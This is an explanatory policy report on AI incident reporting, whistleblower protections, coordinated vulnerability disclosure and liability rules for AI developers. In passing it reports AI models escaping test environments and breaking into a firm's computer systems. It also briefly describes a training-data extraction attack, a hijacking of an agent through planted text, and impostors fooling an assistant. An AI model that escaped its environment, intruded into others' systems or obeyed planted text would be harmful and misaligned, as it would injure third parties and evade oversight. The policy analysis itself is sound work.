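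The order partly fills a gap in the government's framework for testing powerful models before release, which has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The order requires companies to disclose incidents but sets out no procedure for doing so. The White House showed companies the final text in early August but did not let them copy or photograph it, so some companies that are supposed to follow it are working from memory. A White House official told Axios that work with the industry on the framework was continuing. Congress has not passed a law that defines an AI incident or decides who should investigate one.

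### Why companies hold back

A company that discloses an incident risks lawsuits, worried customers and questions from regulators. It may also reveal trade secrets or a weakness it has not yet fixed. In the first days it often doesn't know what happened, and the staff who could write the report are trying to contain the damage.

Voluntary disclosure also puts the more open companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. When KQED reported on the break-in in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. Other companies may have had escapes that they did not disclose.

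Suppose a developer finds out that its model has broken into a small firm's computer systems and the firm hasn't noticed. Telling the firm and the public would cost the developer $10 million in claims and lost customers. If it keeps quiet, there is a one in five chance that the break-in becomes public anyway, at a cost of $20 million, so its expected cost is $4 million.

Even if California's law covered the incident, its maximum penalty of $1 million would raise the expected cost of silence to $4.2 million. Disclosure would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $30 million. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, though the Commission could impose much less.

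A higher chance of discovery can discourage silence, as a fine can. If the harm had a one in two chance of becoming public, silence would cost the developer 10 million on average, the same as disclosure, even without a fine. That chance depends largely on whether employees can safely talk.

### Employees who tell outsiders

SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to public safety or a violation of the act. In a lawsuit, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

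The act's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on general employment law. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

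That omission is relevant to a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

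The researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A developer has a legitimate interest in controlling what information it releases, and it might give evaluators less access if they received confidential material through unofficial channels. But evaluators depend on candid conversations with staff, who know which tests went badly and which questions official summaries leave out. Employees may avoid those conversations if they can't tell which remarks could get them fired under OpenAI's rules on sensitive information. A written policy on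 what staff may discuss with an evaluator, agreed with the evaluator in advance, would remove some of that doubt.

In the EU, technology workers can instead report illegal conduct confidentially to the European Commission through a tool it has launched, according to Fortune (2026).

### Proposals for wider duties

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for potentially serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

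Monitoring would address the main weakness in the deadlines, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed, but it would be expensive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the costs could protect established companies from newer rivals, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar point a year earlier, when arguing for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The current law's revenue threshold would address part of this objection if the new duties applied only to companies above it.

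Arnold and Llerena want to change the reporting criteria so that developers report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced AI abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or that show a safety measure has failed, whether or not anyone was hurt. To limit the burden, they suggest a brief first notice followed by a fuller account, confidential handling, and combined reports for minor events. They also want agencies to have the power to demand details, because the current forms require little more than a date and a short description.

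California could adopt some of this by amending SB 53. The governor's office told Mission Local that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the act's required yearly review covers only the definitions of which models and developers it applies to, so the legislature would have to decide separately to widen the definition of an incident.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. He has an interest in saying so, but the earlier bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which could have examined OpenAI's monitoring before anything went wrong. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws, and recommends that California ensure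 it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Even if developers had to report more to the state, an injured company would still depend on the developer's goodwill to be told. California already requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, so a business that an AI model broke into might have to notify its own customers even though the developer had no duty to notify the business. A rule could require developers to tell any outside organisation as soon as they know their model has entered its systems. This rule would not depend on a finding about catastrophic risk or deception. The notice itself would cost very little, so the developer's main expense would be any claims that followed.

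## Who should be told about a flaw before it causes harm?

Incident reports reach the authorities after someone has been harmed, but a warning about a flaw can come earlier. The sister's address would have stayed private if someone had noticed that plausible impostors could fool the assistant and had told the shop. Security researchers and software companies have argued about such warnings for decades, and AI developers have borrowed much of what they worked out.

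### How software makers came to accept deadlines

In the early 1990s a researcher could report a vulnerability to the software's vendor and hear nothing for months. The vendor lost little by ignoring the report, because its customers suffered the break-ins. Some researchers therefore published everything they found, often with working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. Vendors hurried to fix faults that their customers were reading about, but criminals could read the lists too.

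Coordinated vulnerability disclosure grew out of that dispute. The researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes after an agreed time. The vendor can write a fix before most attackers hear of the flaw, and it knows it cannot delay forever.

A disclosure usually begins with a researcher's private report, which describes the fault, lists the affected versions and explains how to reproduce it. The vendor confirms the fault, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a fix. If several vendors use the same faulty code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, may contact them all. The vendor then releases the fix, normally with a CVE number, which identifies the fault in a public catalogue so that customers can check whether they are affected. The researcher publishes the technical details at the same time or some weeks later.

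By default, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, allows 90 days and states the deadline in every report (Google Project Zero, 2019). Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if the vendor releases a fix on day 40, the team publishes the details on day 70, so users have 30 days to install the fix. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway, though it may wait up to 14 more days if the vendor can finish in that time. The vendor gets only seven days if attackers are already using the vulnerability.

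In 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, but withholds technical details (Willis, 2025). The trial is meant to shorten the time a fix takes to reach users' devices, which can be long when other companies build on the faulty software. A hospital that knows a fix is coming can schedule time to install it. Attackers also learn which product to examine, but its name alone helps them very little.

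### Whether publication makes vendors faster

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how quickly vendors released fixes before and after a vulnerability became public. Publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, if the chance of a fix were 1% each day, half of vulnerabilities would have a fix by day 69, but if it were 2.5%, half would have one by day 28.

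Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities, and more slowly to those that CERT/CC had not published, so it may matter who does the publishing. The data predate today's cloud services and AI tools. Researchers may have chosen to publish vulnerabilities that vendors were about to fix anyway, which would exaggerate the effect of publication. But a vendor that hurried to finish before a deadline is recorded as quick without publication, which would hide part of the effect.

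*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), by the same research group, offers an explanation for the delay. In its economic model, a vendor typically releases its fix later than would be best for society because it does not bear all of its customers' losses. A public body can correct this by shortening the protected period before the flaw is published. A longer period does not always produce a better fix.

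Publication can also help attackers before users are protected. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied its effect on attackers as well as vendors in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (2004). In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that fixing a previously secret vulnerability caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. When the vulnerability was already public, the fix reduced attacks, though they slowly rose again later. Releasing a fix therefore in effect publishes the flaw, which is the reason for Project Zero's 30-day wait.

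Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals have found a vulnerability on their own and break into five companies a day. If the vendor takes 180 days to fix it, they break into 900 companies. If the vendor knows the flaw will be published after 90 days, it might finish by day 80, which would limit the total to 400. But if it needs until day 110, publication attracts more criminals, and at 50 break-ins a day for the last 20 days the total rises to 1,450. On these figures, the deadline reduces the expected number of break-ins only if vendors meet it more than about 52% of the time.

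AI changes this calculation because criminals with good models rely less on published details to exploit a flaw. If they were already breaking into 20 companies a day, 180 days of secrecy would leave 3,600 victims, while a deadline would leave only 2,800 even if the vendor missed it. But this assumes that the deadline makes the vendor work faster, and a volunteer who already works every evening may be unable to.

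### Why AI models fit the system badly

Developers can seldom remove a flaw from an AI model as completely as they can remove faulty code from a program such as curl. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to reproduce passages of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI, waited 90 days and then published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. A developer can block that request, but the model still holds the memorised text, and a different request might extract it.

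Developers and researchers may also disagree about when a flaw counts as fixed. Suppose retraining the assistant cuts impostors' success rate from one attempt in five to one in fifty. The developer could reasonably announce an improvement, but an impostor who tried 35 times would still have about an even chance of getting an address. A deadline for fixing the flaw is of little use until someone decides what success rate is low enough.

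The shop could not repair the model even if it knew everything about the flaw, but it could require proof of identity or disconnect the order records. It would therefore need the warning long before the developer finished retraining. But if the developer warned 10,000 shops, the flaw would almost certainly become public within a week. A software vendor can usually keep quiet until the fix is ready because its customers can do nothing useful in the meantime, whereas an AI developer that stays silent prevents its customers from protecting themselves.

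The same attack often works on several developers' models because the models are trained on similar data with similar methods. A researcher who reports the flaw to only one developer leaves the others' customers exposed, and the first developer to publish its fix could show attackers what to try on other models.

If a flaw in an open-weight model harms the people who run it, publishing the flaw gives them a reason to switch to a newer version. But if the flaw lets users strip out the model's safeguards, a newer version does not help, because criminals will keep the old files. Publishing the method then mostly helps criminals, although it also gives defenders some warning.

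Some AI flaws are less awkward. For example, a bug in the software that connects an agent to a customer's email is an ordinary vulnerability that the developer can fix in the usual way.

### Reporting flaws in a model

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI. Researchers would follow agreed rules while testing and file standard reports that let a developer quickly see which version was affected and reproduce the behaviour. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who kept to the rules. A coordinating body would then pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, including other developers and deployers.

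With such a system, a customer who discovered that the assistant was giving out addresses would not have to guess whether to tell the shop, the software firm or the developer. The shop would also learn of problems that other shops had found. But easy reporting brings large numbers of reports, which can overwhelm the people who read them, as curl's maintainers have shown. The coordinating body would need paid staff to sort the reports, and its records of unfixed flaws would be a target for criminals.

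*Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an older Anthropic statement, called for a narrower process in which developers would tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. This would deal with tricks that work on several models, but outside researchers and shops would still depend on what developers chose to share.

#### What developers accept today

OpenAI runs two programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. One covers ordinary security vulnerabilities. OpenAI says the other accepts problems that pose meaningful abuse or safety risks even if they don't count as vulnerabilities, such as text planted by an attacker that reliably hijacks a user's agent. This second programme pays up to $7,500 for a serious problem that researchers can reproduce consistently, SecurityWeek reports. It doesn't cover general ways around the company's content rules, according to SecurityBrief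 UK.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that, to qualify, a researcher must be able to reproduce the behaviour at least half the time. This rule saves staff from investigating one-off oddities, but it also excludes some flaws that could cause harm. An impostor's trick that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet someone who tried it ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

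Even a flaw that OpenAI accepts may not be publicly recorded. OpenAI says it generally requests CVE numbers for software it distributes, but not for problems on its own servers. This makes sense for a bug the company can fix without customers having to do anything. But most deployers use models on someone else's servers, so they cannot look up a model's past flaws as they would a database program's.

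Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers technical vulnerabilities in its own systems, Anthropic promises to evaluate good-faith reports promptly. In the terms of its paid programme, it supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone else that a vulnerability even exists until it confirms in writing that they may. Read literally, this would stop a researcher from warning a shop whose assistant was exposed. The request protects customers while Anthropic prepares a fix, but a researcher with no fixed disclosure date has less influence over the company than Project Zero has over a vendor.

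#### Protection for the people who test

Longpre and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who test AI models for flaws, because that testing can look just like misuse. A developer can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue, so a cautious researcher may leave the flaw alone, and the public then loses a free warning.

A developer's promise cannot remove the whole risk. The executive order of June 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to enter computers illegally, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The order is aimed at criminals, but a researcher whose agent entered another company's systems during a test might have to convince a prosecutor that this was not a crime. OpenAI also cannot give permission on behalf of other companies. Its programme requires tests of connections to outside tools to comply with those tools'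 terms, according to SecurityBrief UK.

Researchers also depend on laws written for other purposes. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that the US Copyright Office was taking comments until 28 September on renewing a set of exemptions, including one for security research. It also reported that Anthropic paused outside safety testing in early September, the same week OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Legal protection would not have helped those testers, because they also need the developer to give them access.

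### When the developer's model finds the flaw

AI developers now report flaws as well as receiving reports of them, because their models find vulnerabilities in other people's software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) attributes the company's decision to publish a policy on such findings to the growing ability of AI systems. That policy, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), sets no fixed deadline, and OpenAI usually publishes only when the vendor agrees. OpenAI makes exceptions if attackers are using the vulnerability, if the vendor cannot be reached or does not act with appropriate diligence, or if the law requires publication. It may also tell government agencies and coordinators without the vendor's consent.

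Anthropic used a 90-day disclosure deadline in 2026. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets much shorter deadlines for vulnerabilities that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027.

| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline if there is no fix | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 days for the rest | None |
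| Possible extension | 14 days | 14 days | Not applicable |
| Deadline if attackers are using it | 7 days | 7 days | None, but OpenAI may publish |
| Wait after a fix before full details | 30 days | Usually 30 days | Usually until the vendor agrees |

A short deadline makes sense if others will soon find the same vulnerability. VulnCheck warns that attackers may also rediscover Anthropic's findings still waiting in its queue. If they do, secrecy protects users for less time, as in the example of 20 break-ins a day.

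But maintainers may struggle to keep up. curl's team took 29 days to deal with September's dangerous fault, so it would have met the new deadline with one day to spare. According to Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of the company's 5,087 reports by 2 November, though many of those were probably recent. Under the new policy, Anthropic will refer a report to an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence and publish it when the deadline arrives. If a project's only maintainer is on holiday, its users could learn of the vulnerability at the same time as attackers.

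Anthropic has tried to ease the burden on maintainers. It will usually accept a maintainer's judgement of how serious a vulnerability is, which determines the deadline, and it will not send a project a large batch without first trying to agree on a pace. It also intends to suggest a fix where it can. If the same mistake appears in many projects, it aims to tell all of them before publishing. Longpre and colleagues want a similar service for flaws that several AI models share.

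OpenAI's approach is easier on maintainers because it sets no deadline, but users of a slow vendor's product could remain exposed indefinitely without knowing about the flaw. OpenAI can protect itself in the meantime, because its staff check whether the company uses the affected product and bring in the relevant teams if it does. Any finder would do the same, but a company that has already protected itself has less reason to press the vendor. Arora and colleagues found that publication speeds up fixes, which suggests that OpenAI gives up some useful pressure.

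The two companies also check reports differently before sending them. OpenAI requires a security engineer to review every report. Under Anthropic's policy, a human researcher generally confirms each finding, but about 63% of the reports it had sent by November had not gone through its outside security firms. Some maintainers had asked to receive reports without that outside review.

In May 2026 Anthropic told organisations in Project Glasswing that they could share their findings with other firms, government agencies, maintainers, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Congressman Josh Gottheimer had written to the company that week, amid concern in Washington that limits on sharing could hold back defenders outside the programme.

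### The American clearinghouse

The clearinghouse ordered in June is the US government's attempt to coordinate the sharing of information about flaws. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to set it up with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute fixes on a large scale. Participation is voluntary, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

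In July the government launched a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share their findings and avoid duplicating work, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The White House's cyber director said the group included developers of open-source AI models but did not name them. When the order came out, Davis Wright Tremaine noted that it left open who could join the clearinghouse. A small software firm whose product appears in the findings would want to know whether it could take part or would only receive a message.

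The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, started a separate effort called Akrites on 25 June. Its roughly 20 founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to *Policy Pulse*. Akrites gives critical open-source projects a shared security team and a single disclosure process, so a maintainer could deal with one familiar team instead of several companies with different deadlines.

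Both bodies handle vulnerabilities that AI finds in software, but neither was set up to collect reports of flaws in the AI models themselves. A deployer therefore still has nowhere to look up what other deployers have discovered about the same model.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. If somebody finds a shortcut, no vendor can issue a fix, so everyone who uses that method has to move to another one, which can take years. Anybody who recorded messages encrypted with the old method may be able to read them.

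In Anthropic's first case, a company researcher and a model found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that the US standards agency, NIST, was considering for future use. Anthropic says it told HAWK's designers in June 2026, shared advance copies with government and industry, and notified NIST's public mailing list when it published in July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July. Hardly anyone had to replace it, because it was still only a candidate.

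Anthropic's next results concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards meant to resist future quantum computers. Both rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum method that could in theory solve such problems faster than any known before. Anthropic gave drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published on 30 November, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). At the sizes in real use, the method is far slower than previously known attacks. A group of independent cryptographers estimated that breaking the standards with it would take a number of operations at least 302 digits long.

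Two weeks of private review seems reasonable for a result that did not yet threaten anyone and that other researchers needed to check. Anthropic also published three papers that strengthened confidence in a slower alternative, and admitted it was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. NIST had already chosen a backup built on different mathematics. The review group expects others to improve the attack, so people planning systems that must last decades needed to hear about it.

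The secrecy did not last the full two weeks. On 28 November the Guardian described rumours of major discoveries at AI companies, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, published a post to reassure customers. That weekend Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, announced the 21-member review group, then had to explain that it was independent of the company and that his post was not a hint. The group advises on how to disclose broken encryption and whom to tell, but its website does not state how it chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority, according to Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. For two days, outsiders could not tell whether the rumours concerned a theoretical result or a catastrophe. A notice like Project Zero's, naming the standards and the publication date, might have calmed the rumours or might have frightened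 people who had heard only that their encryption had a problem.

A more serious finding came the following week. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, government agencies announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin's price plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared as investors tried to reconcile the messages.

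On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet. The newer standards do not share them. The companies said there was no immediate threat and that they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". Withholding the details is easier to defend here than for a bug in curl, because organisations need far longer than 30 days to replace their encryption. But since two companies found the weaknesses separately, a third may do the same and tell nobody. A small bank now has to decide how quickly to replace its encryption without knowing what the weaknesses are, while the companies that found them can use the details to plan their own replacement.

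## Would making developers pay lead them to take more care?

Developers would have more reason to fix flaws if they had to pay for the damage, but deployers that expected compensation would have less reason to protect themselves. Making developers pay therefore works best for harms that developers can prevent more cheaply than anyone else, and it works only if victims can prove where the harm came from.

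### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply, and let that party decide whether prevention is worth the money.

Suppose a flaw in a model will cost each of 1,000 deployers $200,000. The developer can remove the flaw for $20 million, or each deployer can block it with a $60,000 filter.

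| What happens (millions of dollars) | Cost of prevention | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Every deployer buys a filter | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| The developer removes the flaw | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The developer's fix removes three quarters of the loss | 20 | 50 | 70 |

If the deployers bear the loss, each will spend 60,000 dollars to avoid losing 200,000. Together they will spend 60 million on a problem the developer could have solved for 20 million, wasting 40 million. If the developer bore the loss, it would spend the 20 million to avoid paying out 200 million.

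The answer changes if the developer's fix works only partly. If it removes three quarters of the loss, the fix and the remaining losses together cost 70 million, which is more than the filters cost. The fix is cheaper than the filters only if it removes more than 80% of the loss. Below that level, making the developer pay for everything could cost more in total than leaving the loss with the deployers, unless the developer offered to buy their filters. Lawmakers who want to put the cost on the right party therefore need to know how well a fix would work, and the developer may not know until it has tried.

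### Why deployers rarely pay for the fix together

If the 1,000 deployers shared the cost of a complete fix, each would pay 20,000 dollars, a third of the price of a filter. They would probably still buy the filters, because each deployer benefits from the fix whether or not it contributes and would rather let the others pay. With fewer than 334 contributors, each share would exceed the 60,000-dollar price of a filter.

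The deployers would also have to find one another, and only the developer has the customer list. Some compete with each other, and others will already have bought a filter because they could not leave the flaw open for months while the rest negotiated. The developer might ask for far more than 20 million, knowing that the alternative costs its customers 60 million.

The developer could avoid all this by removing the flaw and charging each customer 20,000 dollars more. But customers will pay extra only if they can tell that the model is safer than a cheaper rival, and developers publish too little for most customers to judge this. If the flaw harmed bystanders instead of deployers, deployers would not buy even the filters, and the full 200 million would be lost.

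### Negligence, strict liability and shared precautions

In Steven Shavell's analysis, both negligence and strict liability can lead a company to take the right amount of care. Under strict liability, the developer in the example compares the 20 million with the 200 million it would otherwise pay. Under negligence, it removes the flaw because a court would otherwise find it careless. A developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing under negligence for the harm that remains.

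Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of a risky activity they allow. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the grocery store. He drives carefully, so hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent, but the extra miles put pedestrians at extra risk. Strict liability would make him weigh that risk against the view. Similarly, a developer that tests every model properly could release ten a year instead of five and, under negligence, pay nothing for the additional harm.

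Often neither side can prevent the harm alone. Suppose the developer's fix removes three quarters of the loss. A simple identity check, costing each deployer 10,000 dollars, removes the rest but works only with the fix. Doing both costs 30 million dollars, half the price of the filters.

A developer that had to compensate every deployer, however careless, would make the fix. The deployers would then have no reason to add the check, and the total would be 70 million. A negligence rule does better, because the developer makes the fix to avoid being found negligent, and the deployers add the check because they bear the remaining losses. Strict liability also works if the developer can refuse to compensate deployers that skipped an obvious precaution. The court then has to decide what a careful shop would have done, which is probably easier than deciding what a careful AI laboratory would have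 done.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that negligence law is inadequate for frontier AI because courts ask which precaution was missing, and some dangerous behaviour emerges in ways that no known precaution would have stopped. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Courts have held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He also found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

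### What economic models predict

Economists have studied a similar problem in software security. In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (2011), August and Tunca compared three policies: making the vendor pay for damage, making it pay for customers' patching costs, and setting government security standards. In their model, customers share a network, so one who doesn't install a patch endangers others too.

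In the short run, making the vendor pay for damage did not improve welfare. In the long run, when the vendor could invest in safer software, it helped only if attackers were likely enough to strike before a patch existed. When such attacks were rare, government standards could do better than either kind of payment. This makes sense because customers can protect themselves once a patch is out, and the promise of compensation gives them less reason to install it.

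In the model in Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang's *Security Patch Management* (2008), a vendor releases patches at intervals, a firm installs them at intervals, and losses are lowest when the two schedules match. Sharing the cost of patching could bring mismatched schedules together, but liability alone could not.

Deployers of a hosted AI model usually have no patch to install, because the developer changes the model for everyone at once. That strengthens the case for making developers pay for flaws in the model itself. The same argument doesn't apply to settings that only the deployer controls, such as whether a shop's assistant can read addresses.

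#### A model of unreliable AI advice

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) applies this question to AI. In its model, a professional such as a doctor or an architect decides, with advice from an AI system, whether to do something that may harm third parties. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the professional can't see how much the developer has spent. He can pay to check the advice, but a check misses some errors. If harm follows, his reputation suffers no matter who pays the compensation.

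For any given level of AI accuracy, making the professional liable leads him to use and check the AI exactly as much as he should. Making the developer liable distorts these choices. The professional may use the AI partly to shift the blame, or use it too little because he knows he won't bother to check it and still fears for his reputation. But the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy unless it is liable, since its customer cannot see the investment. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the professional should be liable only where it is critical that he checks the AI.

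As the technology improves, checking its answers becomes less worthwhile, and making the developer liable does more good. In the model, an unreliable answer is still right half the time by luck, so if 20% of answers are unreliable, 10% are wrong. A check that exposes half of the unreliable answers will catch a wrong one in 5% of cases. If a wrong answer costs 50,000 dollars, the check is worth about 2,500 dollars. Once only 2% of answers are unreliable, it is worth about 250 dollars, so a check that costs 500 dollars is no longer worth making.

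De Chiara and colleagues find that better technology can backfire by persuading people to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile. They also find that if people become better at checking, the developer may respond by making its system less accurate. Both results make it harder to design a rule. The paper also considers a rule under which the developer pays only if the professional did his checks. That rule leaves even fewer cases in which the professional should be liable, but it requires courts to verify what he checked.

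The model has one developer, one customer and no data from real companies, so it can show the direction of these effects but not their size. It does explain why the usual answer for ordinary products, making users alone liable for harm to third parties, may fail for AI. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that this approach works well if users can afford to pay and can see how much the manufacturer invested in safety. Deployers of AI rarely meet both conditions.

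### Proposals that point in opposite directions

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill that would shield developers from most claims over catastrophes, while Anthropic has opposed it and supported another bill.

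Congress also has several proposals. Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers in September (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products (Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

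| Proposal | Trigger and threshold | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or over $1 billion of property damage, counted over 12 months; or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Developers, even if careful | Model text |
| Illinois SB 3444 (backed by OpenAI) | Death or serious injury of 100 people, or over $1 billion of property damage | Victims, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | Before the legislature in April 2026 |
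| Illinois SB 3261 (backed by Anthropic) | Death, injury or severe emotional distress of a child | Developers | Before the legislature in April 2026 |
| Senate duty of care | "Catastrophic risks" | The reported terms concern prevention, not compensation | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Hacking by AI agents | Developers and operators, who could also face criminal charges | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
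| CLAIM Act | Harm to third parties | Developers | Draft in October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Harm from an AI system | Developers and deployers | Introduced in 2025 |

Most of these proposals would not help the 1,000 deployers, whose losses of 200 million dollars fall far short of a billion and involve no child or hacker. The AI LEAD Act comes closest. It covers harm to businesses as well as consumers and, according to the table of contents on Congress.wiki, has a part on "unconscionable liability limitations", which could affect clauses that cap a customer's claim at a year's fees.

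#### The model bill and the Illinois shield

The Institute's bill and SB 3444 treat the same disasters in opposite ways. If a model killed 99 people and injured nobody else, both would leave ordinary law in place. If it killed 100, the Institute's bill would make the developer liable without proof of carelessness, while SB 3444 would free the developer from liability if it had been careless but not reckless.

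SB 3444 requires a published safety plan in return, but includes no way to enforce one. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the bill sets "the bar very low", since companies that engage in highly dangerous activities are usually liable for harm regardless of their state of mind. Weil called the exchange "pretty indefensible". An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

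The Institute's bill would apply to developers that have used more than roughly 10^26 calculations to train a model. It covers development and training as well as release, so an accident during testing would count if it were large enough. It adds up the harm that all of a developer's models cause over 12 months. Developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly liable, and could divide the cost according to how much each had contributed. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

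Deployers, hosts and users would not be liable under the bill, though they could still face claims under other laws. Any contract that made them cover the developer's liability under the bill would be void. This would protect customers that cannot test the model from being made to pay for a catastrophe by contract terms, but it would also remove the developer's simplest way of making a careless customer share the cost.

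#### The federal proposals

Under the Senate draft, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block some releases, and the federal courts would have a role. Reuters could not establish which steps would count as reasonable.

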